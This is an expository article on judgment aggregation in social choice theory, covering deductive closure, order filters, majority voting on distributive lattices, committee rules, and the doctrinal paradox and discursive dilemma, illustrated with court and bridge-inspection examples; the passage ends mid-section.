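# Judgment Aggregation under Implication: Merging Deductively Closed Sets of Propositions

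## Propositions, implication and closed judgment sets

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' individual judgments on several propositions into collective judgments. It belongs to social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, and uses logic to determine which propositions follow from others. Courts with several judges, expert panels, company boards and legislative committees all face this problem. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces the current field to work on collegial courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager began publishing in 1986, and its first formal model to a 2002 paper he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit.

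Aggregating judgments is difficult because accepting some propositions commits a person to others. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts on the climate of 2050. The experts must judge whether the concentration of greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if it does, and whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. An expert who expects the high concentration and accepts the conditional must also accept that the ocean will be ice-free. The experts may disagree on all three questions, but the panel must still issue one set of judgments, and its readers will expect that set to be as coherent as any single expert's.

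In the standard legal example, which List also uses, three judges must decide whether a defendant was contractually obliged not to do something (p) and whether the defendant did it (q). Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable exactly when both are true, so liability is equivalent to the conjunction p-and-q.

### Agendas, judgment sets and rules

A *proposition* is a statement that someone can accept or not accept, such as "the defendant did it". Accepting a proposition usually means believing it. Dietrich (2004), in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, points out that it could also mean wanting the proposition to be true, or making it true, as when the board of a central bank votes on "interest rates are reduced". The formal theory is the same in each case.

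The *agenda* is the set of propositions on which the group must reach a judgment. For the court it is {p, q, p-and-q}, with or without the three negations, and the literature uses both conventions. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, build the agenda from pairs, each containing a proposition and its negation, and exclude tautologies and contradictions. Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices*, allow any finite collection of propositions with an implication relation between them and do not require negations. If not-p is on the agenda, the record distinguishes a judge who denies p from one who is silent about it. Otherwise, it shows only that the judge did not accept p.

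A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that a person or the group accepts. A judge who finds only that there was an obligation has the judgment set {p}. A *profile* lists one judgment set for each individual. If Judge A accepts everything, Judge B accepts only p and Judge C accepts nothing, the profile is ({p, q, p-and-q}, {p}, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set. An *aggregation rule* is a function that maps each admissible profile to a collective judgment set. Majority voting on each proposition maps this profile to {p}, because two of the three judges accept p and only Judge A accepts q or p-and-q. Requiring unanimity instead gives ∅.

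### Entailment and the rationality conditions

A set of propositions *entails* a proposition if that proposition is true in every case where all members of the set are true. The set {p, q} entails p-and-q, but {p} alone does not. A set is *consistent* if all its members can be true at once. The set {p, not-(p-and-q)} is consistent, because there may have been an obligation and no breach, whereas {p, q, not-(p-and-q)} is inconsistent. Either notion can be defined in terms of the other. List, for example, defines a set as entailing a proposition when adding the proposition's negation makes the set inconsistent.

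A judgment set is *complete* if it contains, for each proposition on the agenda, either that proposition or its negation. On the court's agenda, {p, not-q, not-(p-and-q)} is complete. A judgment set is *weakly consistent* if it never contains both a proposition and its negation, so {p, not-p} is not weakly consistent. It is *deductively closed* if it contains every agenda proposition that its members entail, taken singly or together. On the same agenda, {p, q} is not closed because it lacks p-and-q.

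The conditions come apart in several ways, as some judgment sets on the agenda with negations show:

| Judgment set | Complete | Weakly consistent | Consistent | Deductively closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q, p-and-q} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {p, q} | no | yes | yes | no |
| ∅ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {p, q, not-(p-and-q)} | yes | yes | no | no |
| the whole agenda | yes | no | no | yes |

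Dietrich and List set out the relations between these conditions in a short lemma. Consistency implies weak consistency. The converse fails in general, as {p, q, not-(p-and-q)} shows, but it holds for closed sets. An inconsistent closed set has a minimal inconsistent subset, meaning one that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. If s is a member of this subset, the other members are jointly consistent and entail not-s. The closed set therefore contains both s and not-s, so it is not weakly consistent.

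By the last part of the lemma, a complete set is consistent if and only if it is weakly consistent and deductively closed. So every complete and consistent set is closed. Suppose a judge accepts p and q. Completeness requires her to accept either p-and-q or its negation. Accepting the negation would make her inconsistent, so she accepts p-and-q, as closure requires. The same reasoning works for any entailment on any agenda of this kind. Closure is therefore a separate requirement only for people or groups that leave some questions open. Groups often do, because a rule that requires broad agreement leaves the group with no view on questions where agreement is lacking.

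*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) restates these equivalences in terms of truth, using the same underlying logic. It replaces judges with rival ways of making a vague word precise. An incomplete set then has truth-value "gaps", and a set containing both a proposition and its negation has "gluts".

Dietrich shows that most of the lemma requires only four conditions on the logic: every proposition entails itself, adding premises never removes an entailment, the empty set is consistent, and every consistent set extends to a consistent set containing a member of each proposition-negation pair. Predicate logic and many modal logics (such as logics of necessity or permission) meet these conditions. The steps that derive consistency from closure also require that a set entails a proposition whenever adding the proposition's negation would make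 the set inconsistent. Some logics designed to limit what follows from a contradiction violate this requirement, and in them a set can be complete, weakly consistent and closed but still inconsistent.

Definitions of closure also differ. Dietrich's main definition requires a judgment set to contain every proposition on the agenda that the whole set entails, while Dietrich and List require only those that its consistent subsets entail. The two definitions differ only for inconsistent sets. In classical logic, a judge who accepts both q and not-q must accept the entire agenda under Dietrich's definition, but only what follows from consistent subsets of her judgments under Dietrich and List's.

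### How implication orders propositions

One proposition implies another when the first, on its own, entails the second. Every proposition implies itself, and if a implies b and b implies c, then a implies c. A relation with these two properties is called a preorder. A preorder is also a *partial order* if no two different items imply each other.

Sentences do not meet that requirement, because "the defendant was obliged and did it" and "the defendant did it and was obliged" are different sentences that imply each other. Savaglio and Vannucci therefore treat a proposition as a whole set of logically equivalent sentences, so that the two wordings are one item on the agenda. Logicians do the same to entire languages and call the result a Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra. Merging equivalent sentences does not hide any difference between judges here, because a judgment set that contains whatever its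 members imply will contain either both of two equivalent sentences or neither.

Equivalence can depend on background assumptions. Without the legal doctrine, "the defendant is liable" is not logically equivalent to p-and-q. Dietrich handles such cases by adding the fixed constraint, here the doctrine, as an axiom and asking what follows from it together with a judge's premises. Liability and p-and-q then entail each other and merge into one proposition. This is legitimate as long as no judge disputes the doctrine, but a disputed doctrine belongs on the agenda too.

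If we treat equivalent sentences as one proposition, implication partially orders the agenda. By convention, a stronger proposition is placed below those it implies. In {p, q, p-and-q}, the conjunction is at the bottom, with p and q above it. Neither p nor q implies the other, so neither is above the other.

An *order filter*, also called an up-set, is a set of propositions that contains everything implied by any single member. Whoever accepts a proposition in the set also accepts whatever lies above it. The court's three propositions have eight subsets, and five of them are order filters: ∅, {p}, {q}, {p, q} and the whole agenda. The three failures are {p-and-q}, {p, p-and-q} and {q, p-and-q}, each of which has the conjunction without one or both of its parts. (Some mathematicians reserve the word "filter" for up-sets that also contain, for any two members, something that implies both. The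 set {p, q} would not qualify.)

### One premise or several

All of the five order filters except {p, q} are deductively closed. Neither p nor q alone implies the other or p-and-q, but together they imply p-and-q, which is missing from the set. A judge with this judgment set has found that there was an obligation and that the defendant did the forbidden thing, but has not drawn the conclusion.

The gap comes from a difference between two kinds of implication. In a *single-premise implication*, one proposition implies another, as p-and-q implies p. In a *joint-premise implication*, the conclusion follows only from two or more propositions combined, as p-and-q follows from p together with q. A partial order compares propositions in pairs, so it can represent single-premise implications but not joint-premise ones.

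Every deductively closed set is an order filter, because closure covers single premises along with everything else. On an agenda without joint-premise implications the converse holds too, and the two notions coincide. (A tautology on the agenda would spoil this slightly: it follows from no premises at all, so the empty set would be an order filter without being closed. That is one reason to keep tautologies off.)

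The mismatch disappears if we replace the conjunction with a disjunction. The agenda {p, q, p-or-q} also has five order filters: ∅, {p-or-q}, {p, p-or-q}, {q, p-or-q} and the whole agenda. All five are deductively closed, since p-or-q follows from p alone and from q alone, and no implication on this agenda requires two premises. But adding the negations introduces a joint-premise implication, because p-or-q and not-p together entail q. Whether an agenda is free of such implications therefore depends on all its propositions together.

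The disjunction also shows that a person's judgment set can be closed even if they haven't decided whether each proposition is true or false. The four closed subsets of {p, q, p-and-q} match the four ways in which p and q can be true or false, but {p-or-q}, a closed subset of {p, q, p-or-q}, matches none of them. It fits someone who is sure that at least one of p and q is true but cannot say which.

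Terminology varies in the literature. Savaglio and Vannucci present the merging of "judgments with their implications" as one application of their theory of voting. They describe a judgment as a deductively closed set and identify such sets with order filters. This identification is accurate if every implication in the agenda has a single premise. For the agenda {p, q, p-and-q}, however, it would count {p, q} as closed, even though p and q together imply p-and-q. From here on, an "order filter" need only be closed under implications from single premises, while a "deductively closed" set must also be closed under implications from joint premises.

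### Conditions on the aggregation rule

So far the conditions have concerned judgment sets. Others concern the rule that combines them, and four recur throughout the theory.

*Independence* requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on who accepts that proposition. If judges change their minds about q but none changes sides on p, the court's finding on p stays the same. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, gives an equivalent condition in terms of *winning coalitions*. Each proposition has a fixed list of these sets of individuals, and the group accepts the proposition exactly when the set of all individuals who accept it is on the list.

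*Anonymity* requires the rule to treat all individuals alike, so that swapping two judges' judgment sets never changes the outcome. A court that always adopts its president's view violates anonymity. Under an independent anonymous rule, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on the size of the coalition that accepts it.

*Monotonicity* requires that if the group accepts a proposition and one more person comes to accept it, the group still accepts it. A rule under which the group accepts whatever an odd number of people accept is independent and anonymous but not monotonic, because the group would stop accepting a proposition when its supporters increased from one to two.

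*Unanimity preservation* has two versions. In the one Endriss uses, the group accepts any proposition that every individual accepts. The other requires the group to adopt a judgment set only when all individuals hold exactly that set. List and colleagues note that the second version implies the stronger first version if the rule is independent and works for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets. Suppose everyone accepts p but they disagree about other matters. In another profile, where everyone holds Judge A's judgment set from the original profile, the group must adopt that set, which contains p. Everyone accepts p in both profiles, so by independence the group accepts p in the original profile too.

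Majority voting on each proposition separately satisfies all four conditions. But the group can still accept p and accept q while rejecting p-and-q, even when every member's judgment set follows the rules of logic.

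## Single-premise implications: why majority voting works on order filters

Majorities can accept p and q separately but not p-and-q, because that conclusion needs two premises. This cannot happen if every implication on the agenda has a single premise, because a majority that accepts a proposition also accepts whatever it implies. Savaglio and Vannucci's model, which treats judgment sets as order filters, fits agendas of this kind. Reaching a consensus then means combining several order filters into one.

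Suppose three inspectors examine a bridge that hangs from several cables. Their agenda has four propositions:

- a: the first cable is corroded
- b: the second cable is corroded
- c: at least one cable is corroded
- d: the second cable is damaged

Proposition a implies c. Proposition b implies both c and d, the latter because corrosion is a kind of damage. No other proposition on the agenda follows from the others, whether taken singly or together. For instance, an inspector who accepts both c and d cannot conclude b, since the second cable may have frayed while some other cable corroded. Order filters and deductively closed sets therefore coincide here, and there are eight of them: ∅, {c}, {d}, {c, d}, {a, c}, {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} and {a, b, c, d}. Each of the other eight subsets breaks an implication. For example, {a, d} includes a without c.

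### The lattice of order filters

Let A and B be order filters. If p belongs to their union, then p belongs to at least one of them, say A. Everything p implies is also in A, and therefore in the union. If p belongs to the intersection, both A and B contain everything p implies, so the intersection does too. Unions and intersections of any number of order filters are therefore order filters.

The argument for unions requires that each implication have only one premise. If a conclusion needs two premises, one may come from A and the other from B. On the court's agenda, {p} and {q} are both deductively closed, but their union lacks p-and-q. The intersection is still closed in this case, because if it contains both premises, so do A and B, and each therefore contains the conclusion.

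The union and intersection of any two order filters on an agenda are also order filters, so the order filters form a lattice under inclusion, meaning that every pair has a meet and a join. The meet of A and B is A∩B, the largest order filter contained in both, and the join is A∪B, the smallest one containing both. The lattice is *bounded*, with ∅ at the bottom and the whole agenda at the top, and *distributive*, since A∩(B∪C) = (A∩B)∪(A∩C) for any sets.

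Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1937 that, up to relabelling, every finite distributive lattice arises from some partial order in this way. Results about order filters therefore apply to many problems that don't involve judgments. Savaglio and Vannucci list nine applications of their theory, including merging experts' proposals for a poverty threshold and merging different evaluators' grades. More recently, *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) used majority voting on such a lattice to combine rival rules for grading people's capabilities.

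### Why majorities respect implication

Suppose p implies q. Each person's judgment set is an order filter, so everyone who accepts p also accepts q. If a majority accepts p, then a majority also accepts q. The propositions accepted by a majority therefore form an order filter.

The proof works for any number of people, odd or even, provided that a majority means more than half. It also works for a chain of implications of any length. If p implies q and q implies r, everyone who accepts p also accepts r, so r has a majority whenever p does.

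The proof requires the voting rule to be monotonic, meaning that an accepted proposition stays accepted if it gains supporters. The earlier rule, under which the group accepts whatever an odd number of people accept, is not monotonic. If one inspector accepts a and c while a second accepts only c, then a has one supporter and c has two. The group therefore accepts a but not c, even though both inspectors respected the implication.

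### The median of three judgment sets

For three people with judgment sets A, B and C, majority voting has a compact formula:

(A∩B) ∪ (B∩C) ∪ (A∩C)

A proposition belongs to this set exactly when it belongs to at least one of the three intersections, meaning that at least two people accept it. Savaglio and Vannucci call this set the *median* of A, B and C. The median is an order filter because the formula uses only unions and intersections. This gives a second proof, for three people, that majority voting respects single-premise implications.

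Suppose the first inspector accepts {a, c}, the second {b, c, d} and the third {d}. The first has found corrosion in the first cable, and the second has found corrosion in the second cable. The third has found damage in the second cable but is not ready to call it corrosion.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector | yes | – | yes | – |
| Second inspector | – | yes | yes | yes |
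| Third inspector | – | – | – | yes |
| Number accepting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority | – | – | yes | yes |
| Intersection | – | – | – | – |
| Union | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The pairwise intersections are {c}, {d} and ∅, so the median is {c, d}. The intersection of all three sets is empty because no proposition has the support of all three inspectors. The union is the whole agenda, which commits the panel to a and b even though only one inspector accepts each. All three results are order filters, so closure alone is no reason to prefer one to another.

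Swapping unions and intersections in the formula gives (A∪B) ∩ (B∪C) ∩ (A∪C), which is the same set. A proposition belongs to all three unions exactly when no two people both leave it out, which means that at least two accept it. Monjardet (2011) notes in *Lattice Theory of Consensus (Aggregation)* that a lattice is distributive exactly when the two expressions agree for every choice of three elements. For five people, the formula is the union of the intersections for all groups of at least three.

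The name "median" comes from the case where the propositions form a chain. Suppose a board must judge whether a project will cost more than one, two and three million pounds. Each proposition implies the ones with lower figures, so the possible judgment sets are nested, and the majority view is that of the member with the middle estimate. At least two of any three members hold a set that contains or equals the median, and at least two hold a set that lies inside or equals it. Savaglio and Vannucci point out that this property fails in other distributive lattices. It fails for the bridge, where nobody on the panel holds the median {c, d}, only the second inspector's set contains it, and only the third's lies inside it.

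In one sense, {c, d} is still in the middle. Let the distance between two judgment sets be the number of propositions on which they differ. The set {c, d} is at distance 2 from the first inspector's set and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 4. The empty set and the whole agenda each have a total of 6. No set has a total below 4, because the panel splits two to one on each of the four propositions, so any verdict on a proposition disagrees with at least one inspector. Monjardet states that, in a distributive lattice with an odd number of voters, the majority outcome is the only element that minimises the total distance.

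With an even number of inspectors, ties create several minimisers. Suppose a fourth inspector joins and accepts {a, c}. Then a and d have two supporters each, b has one and c has three. Keeping the propositions that more than half accept gives {c}, while keeping those that at least half accept gives {a, c, d}. Both sets are order filters, as are {a, c} and {c, d}, which lie between them. All four have the same total distance, 6, and Monjardet shows that the minimisers always form such an interval. The panel can break the ties by adding an imaginary fifth inspector who accepts either nothing, which gives {c}, or everything, which gives {a, c, d}. Savaglio and Vannucci use the same device to express the lattice operations as medians. A∪B is the median of A, B and the whole agenda, and A∩B is the median of A, B and ∅.

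### Committee rules

Majority voting, intersection and union are all *committee rules*, a kind of rule that Monjardet (1990) helped to originate in *Arrowian characterizations of latticial federation consensus functions*. A committee rule starts from a list of winning coalitions. The only restriction on the list is that adding people to a winning coalition produces another winning coalition. For each winning coalition, the rule takes the intersection of its members' judgment sets. It then takes the union of these intersections.

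This two-stage recipe decides each proposition separately, and the group accepts a proposition p exactly when p's supporters form a winning coalition. If p is in the final union, then all members of some winning coalition accept p, and the set of p's supporters includes that coalition and is therefore winning too. Conversely, if p's supporters form a winning coalition, p is in that coalition's intersection and hence in the union. If the winning coalitions are those with more than half the members, the rule is majority voting. If only the whole group wins, it is intersection, and if each person alone is a winning coalition, it is union. A dictatorship is also a committee rule, in which the winning coalitions are those that contain the dictator.

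The same pattern holds for less familiar rules. Suppose the panel accepts a proposition exactly when the chair and at least one other inspector accept it. In the original panel of three, the result is {c} if the first inspector is the chair, {c, d} if the second is, and {d} if the third is. Each result is an order filter, as it must be under any rule defined by a list of coalitions.

#### Different coalitions for different propositions

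A panel may want different coalitions to decide different propositions. Suppose the second inspector is a metallurgist, and the panel lets her alone decide b, that the second cable is corroded, but decides the other propositions by majority. If she accepts {b, c, d} and her colleagues accept nothing, the group accepts b but neither c nor d. It therefore reports that the second cable is corroded without reporting that at least one cable is corroded.

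This cannot happen if, whenever p implies q, every coalition that wins for p also wins for q. When the group accepts p, the supporters of p form a winning coalition for p and hence for q. They all accept q, and any other supporters of q only enlarge the coalition, so the group accepts q.

The condition is also necessary if people may hold any order filter. Suppose p implies q and some coalition wins for p but not for q. Let its members accept p and everything p implies, and let everyone else accept nothing. Then p and q have the same supporters, namely the coalition, so the group accepts p but not q.

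The metallurgist's acceptance must therefore suffice for c and d too. The panel cannot delegate a strong proposition to her and keep full control over the weaker ones that follow from it. It can, however, allow other ways to accept the weaker ones, for example by letting the other two inspectors establish c without her. The same condition applies when a requirement counts only how many people accept a proposition. A weaker proposition then cannot need more acceptances than a stronger one that implies it.

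Savaglio and Vannucci capture all these rules in one formula. They assign each coalition S a fixed element of the lattice, which here is an order filter Z(S), intersect it with the set of propositions that all members of S accept, and then take the union over coalitions. Z(S) is the set of propositions that S has the power to establish. Requiring it to be an order filter restates the condition that a coalition that can establish p can also establish everything p implies. They reach the formula by asking a different question, namely which rules give no individual voter a reason to misreport.

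Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, prove a related result, the Contagion Lemma, for complete and consistent judgment sets. In their setting, a coalition wins for a proposition exactly when the people outside it do not win for the negation. Suppose p implies q, and a coalition wins for p but not for q. The people outside it then win for not-q. If the coalition accepts p and everyone else accepts not-q, the group accepts both, which is inconsistent. So any coalition that wins for p also wins for whatever p implies. The lemma also covers implications that hold only given further propositions, where winning can spread much further.

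### Adding exclusions

Order filters guarantee closure but not consistency, because the partial order records which propositions imply others but not which ones rule each other out. The whole agenda is always an order filter, even if it contains contradictions. Suppose the inspectors add not-d, "the second cable is undamaged". Neither d nor not-d implies the other, so {d, not-d} is an order filter. It even counts as deductively closed under Dietrich and List's definition, which considers only what consistent subsets entail.

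We can add that information as a list of *exclusions*, pairs of propositions that no judgment set may contain together. Exclusions pass down to stronger propositions. If d and not-d exclude each other and b implies d, then b and not-d also exclude each other, because anyone who accepted both would have to accept d. Hirai and Oki (2016) study this combination of a partial order with inconsistent pairs in *A compact representation for minimizers of k-submodular functions*. They require that exclusions be inherited in this way and, in terms of propositions, that nothing on the agenda imply both members of an excluded pair, since such a proposition would contradict itself.

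The enlarged bridge agenda has sixteen order filters, because not-d neither implies nor follows from any of the other four propositions and so can be added to each of the original eight filters or left out. Five of the sixteen contain both d and not-d, which leaves eleven admissible judgment sets: the original eight, {not-d}, {c, not-d} and {a, c, not-d}.

The result of majority voting is always one of these eleven. Suppose that more than half of the inspectors accept d and more than half accept not-d. Then at least one inspector belongs to both majorities and accepts both d and not-d, which the exclusion forbids. With five inspectors, for instance, two majorities need at least six members in total, so they must overlap. So if every inspector respects the exclusions, the majority does too.

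Union fails when one inspector accepts d and another accepts not-d, because the union contains both. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) gives a similar example, in which a rule accepts each of two incompatible propositions if at least one person accepts it. Accepting every proposition that at least half of the group accepts is also unsafe when the group has an even number of members, since two of four inspectors may accept d while the other two accept not-d. Intersection remains safe, because removing propositions from a judgment set cannot create an excluded pair.

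For committee rules in general, exclusions add a second condition. If p and q exclude each other, every coalition that wins for p must share a member with every coalition that wins for q. Otherwise one coalition could accept p and its implications while the other accepted q and its implications, and the group would accept both p and q. This is the two-proposition case of what Nehring and Puppe call the Intersection Property. The rule with a chair satisfies it, since the chair belongs to every winning coalition. The metallurgist's acceptance suffices for b, and therefore for d, so every coalition that wins for not-d must include her. Letting her establish corrosion alone therefore also gives her a veto over declaring the second cable undamaged.

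#### What remains of the lattice

When some pairs of propositions exclude each other, the whole agenda is no longer an admissible judgment set, and the union of two admissible sets may not be admissible. The admissible sets then no longer form a lattice, but they still form a *median semilattice*. Any two sets have a meet, the admissible sets contained in any given one form a distributive lattice, and if every two of three sets have a join, then all three have a common join. Hirai and Oki credit Jean-Pierre Barthélemy and Julien Constantin with proving that orders with inconsistent pairs correspond exactly to the finite median semilattices.

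The last condition holds because each exclusion involves only two propositions. Any two propositions in A∪B∪C both lie in A∪B, B∪C or A∪C, since each comes from one of the three sets. So if none of these pairwise unions contains an excluded pair, neither does A∪B∪C.

It also explains why the median formula still works. The intersections A∩B and B∩C both lie inside B, so their union does too, and a subset of B cannot contain an excluded pair. The same holds for the other two pairs of intersections, which lie inside A and inside C. The union of all three intersections is therefore admissible, and it is the median. This is the same argument as the earlier one about majorities, since any two pairs chosen from three people have a person in common. *Dualities and completions of median algebras and semilattices* (2026) describes distributive lattices as the median semilattices that have a top element.

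Nehring and Puppe give an example in which the only constraints are exclusions. Suppose voters rank candidates, allowing ties, and the agenda contains, for each group of candidates, the proposition that the group forms the bottom of the ranking, meaning that everyone in it ranks strictly below everyone outside it. Two groups can both be bottoms only if one contains the other. Any collection of groups that satisfies this restriction describes a ranking if it includes the group of all candidates, which is trivially a bottom. The constraints are therefore pairwise exclusions, so majority voting always produces a ranking.

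That ranking may not be very informative. Suppose three voters rank x above y above z, y above z above x, and z above x above y. Their smallest bottom groups are {z}, {x} and {y}, and the next ones up are {y, z}, {x, z} and {x, y}. Only the group of all candidates has more than one supporter, so the three candidates tie. If the agenda asks instead whether each candidate is at least as good as each other candidate, the same rankings must satisfy constraints that link three propositions at a time, and majority voting is no longer guaranteed to give a consistent result. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to decide whether asking about bottom groups solves the problem of combining rankings.

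### The reach of pairwise constraints

A constraint can link two propositions in three ways. An implication has the form "not p, or q", and an exclusion has the form "not p, or not q". The third form is "p or q", which requires a judgment set to contain at least one of p and q. Completeness requires this of a proposition and its negation.

Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, covers all three with one argument. Suppose the number of voters is odd and the majority outcome violates a constraint of the form "this or that". Then a majority of voters fails the first part and a majority fails the second. The two majorities share at least one voter, who fails both parts and so violates the constraint individually. Grandi also proves the converse, that with an odd number of voters, majority voting preserves a set of constraints only if the set is equivalent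 to a list of constraints that each involve at most two propositions.

Majority voting is guaranteed to satisfy the third form, "p or q", only when the number of inspectors is odd. If two inspectors out of four accept only p and the other two accept only q, neither proposition has more than half the votes, so the group accepts neither and violates "p or q". Ties don't cause this problem for implications and exclusions, because a group that accepts nothing satisfies both. Hirai and Oki observe that a partial order with inconsistent pairs can express exactly those systems of two-part constraints that are satisfied when nothing is accepted.

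For agendas that contain the negation of every proposition, we can restate the result in terms of minimal inconsistent sets. An implication from p to q makes {p, not-q} inconsistent, and an exclusion between p and q makes {p, q} inconsistent. Grossi, in *A Crash Course in Judgment Aggregation*, calls an agenda *simple* if all its minimal inconsistent sets have exactly two members. Nehring and Puppe prove that majority voting is guaranteed to produce complete and consistent judgment sets exactly when the agenda is simple and the number of people is odd.

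Simplicity is easily lost, for example when the bridge has only two cables and the inspectors treat every proposition they leave out as false. Each of their three judgment sets is still consistent. The first inspector thinks that only the first cable is corroded, the second thinks that only the second is, and the third thinks that neither is, although the second is damaged in some other way. The majority again accepts c and d and leaves out a and b. But the panel has then declared that at least one cable is corroded, that the first is not, and that the second is not. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are contradictory. A majority accepts each statement, although no inspector accepts all three.

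## Conclusions that need several premises: the discursive dilemma

The bridge panel contradicted itself although none of its inspectors did. In the best-known example of this failure, a plaintiff claims that a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid (p) and the defendant's conduct breached it (q), so liability is again equivalent to p-and-q. Judge A thinks both conditions hold. Judge B thinks the contract was valid but not breached. Judge C thinks the contract was invalid, but that the conduct would have breached it had it been valid.

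| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p-and-q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, yet one majority finds that the contract was valid, another finds a breach, and a third finds the defendant not liable.

The defendant loses if the judges vote on validity and breach and then apply the law to the results, but wins if they vote only on liability. Under this law, a direct vote on liability can never hold a defendant liable whom a vote on the conditions would clear. Every judge who finds the defendant liable accepts both p and q, so a majority for liability guarantees a majority for each condition.

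When a conclusion depends on three conditions, a majority can accept each condition even though everyone rejects the conclusion. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks that exactly one of these conditions fails, and each picks a different one. Every condition then has a majority of two to one, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

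List and Pettit point out that disjunctions cause the same problem. On the two-cable bridge, the majority denied that the first cable was corroded and denied that the second was, but accepted that at least one was.

Grandi describes an electoral version, named after the political writer Moisei Ostrogorski. Five voters each support whichever of two parties they agree with on most of three issues. Two agree with the first party on everything. The other three each agree with it on only one issue, a different one for each voter, so they vote for its rival. The first party's position has a three-to-two majority on every issue, but the party loses the election three to two.

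### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

The problem was known before it got its modern names. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet treated a voter's ranking as a list of accepted propositions, such as "x is better than y", and observed that the propositions accepted by majorities can be inconsistent. Grandi also finds early versions of the court's problem in work by Vacca from 1922 and Guilbaud from 1952. Mongin (2012) recounts in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* that Guilbaud wanted to extend the theory of voting from preferences to opinions of all sorts, but that List and Pettit did not know of his work when they developed their own model.

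The theory of judgment aggregation grew out of the study of courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication did not account for the fact that appeal courts decide as groups. Kornhauser introduced the term *doctrinal paradox* in 1992, and Kornhauser and Sager made the paradox a central topic in *The One and the Many* (1993). They illustrated it with the contract case, which they invented because, according to Mongin, the real cases were too intricate to be striking.

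Kornhauser and Sager see the paradox as the conflict between the two methods of reaching a verdict. Voting on liability respects the decision that each judge would make alone, while voting on the conditions gives the court legal reasons for its verdict. They proposed that the judges first discuss questions such as whether the outcome or its rationale is more important, and then take a "metavote" on which method to use. Mongin thinks that their original concern was consistency over time. Suppose the three judges had sat separately in earlier cases, and a fourth judge now wants to follow their precedents. She must choose between their verdicts and their findings on the conditions.

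Pettit renamed the problem the *discursive dilemma* in 2001 to cover any group that bases its decisions on reasons. He also shifted the focus from the conflict between methods to the contradiction among the propositions the group accepts. List and Pettit then modeled the problem formally, with judgment sets, profiles and an aggregation rule, and used the model to prove the field's first impossibility theorem.

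For a court with an odd number of judges who all accept the law, the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma arise in the same profiles. The methods disagree exactly when the majority's verdict differs from the one its findings imply, which is exactly when its findings and verdict are inconsistent. But the doctrinal paradox makes sense only if some propositions are premises and another is the conclusion. The discursive dilemma requires no such division, so it also covers Condorcet's problem. Suppose again that one voter ranks x above y above z, a second ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y. Majorities then put x above y, y above z, and z above x. Any two of these judgments rule out the third, and none of them is the natural conclusion.

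List and Pettit describe the dilemma as a conflict between "individual responsiveness" and "collective rationality". A group that follows the majority on every proposition may contradict itself, so to stay consistent it may have to overrule the majority on at least one. The court could overrule the majority on liability, or it could keep that verdict and give up its finding on validity or on breach.

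Some groups can ignore the conflict. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro's is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants to go to the bistro because it is nearby. One majority thinks the food should decide and another thinks the rib restaurant has the better food, yet two of the three friends want the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should go to the bistro, because a group that combines preferences doesn't need to combine the reasons for them.

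This reply is less convincing for groups that must justify what they do. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will increase defence spending, each time after a majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Unlike the friends, who can forget their reasons after dinner, the party has made public announcements that are relevant to its September decision.

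### Why two majorities are not enough

On the agenda {p, q, p-and-q}, the three judges hold the sets {p, q, p-and-q}, {p} and {q}, all of which are deductively closed. Majority voting gives {p, q}, the only order filter on this agenda that is not deductively closed. It satisfies the two single-premise implications, from p-and-q to p and from p-and-q to q, but violates the joint-premise implication from p and q to p-and-q.

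Judges A and B accept p, and Judges A and C accept q, so only Judge A is committed to p-and-q. When a conclusion needs two premises, only people who accept both have to accept it. Two majorities may share only one person. That is enough to prevent majorities from accepting two propositions that exclude each other, but not enough to give the conclusion a majority. In a court of 101 judges, 51 could accept p and 51 could accept q with only one judge accepting both.

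A failure of closure does not always produce a contradiction. Suppose a fourth judge joins the court and agrees with Judge A. Then p and q have three supporters each, while the judges split two to two on liability. Even if the agenda includes negations, the court accepts only p and q. Its judgment set is consistent, but it omits p-and-q, which follows from the propositions it accepts. The original three judges each take a position on every proposition, so they cannot tie. Their majority accepts not-(p-and-q) along with p and q, which is a contradiction.

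Grandi's proof that majority voting is safe only for constraints on at most two propositions at a time includes a method for constructing such contradictions. The method starts with three propositions from any minimal inconsistent set that has at least three members. Each of three people rejects a different one of these propositions and accepts everything else in the set. Each person's judgments are consistent because the set is minimal. But every proposition in the set has at least two supporters, so the majority accepts the entire inconsistent set. For {p, q, not-(p-and-q)}, this method produces the three judges in the contract case.

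### What intersection, union and majority preserve

In the median formula, closure fails when the union is taken. The judges' pairwise intersections are {p}, {q} and ∅, which are all deductively closed, but their union, {p, q}, is not.

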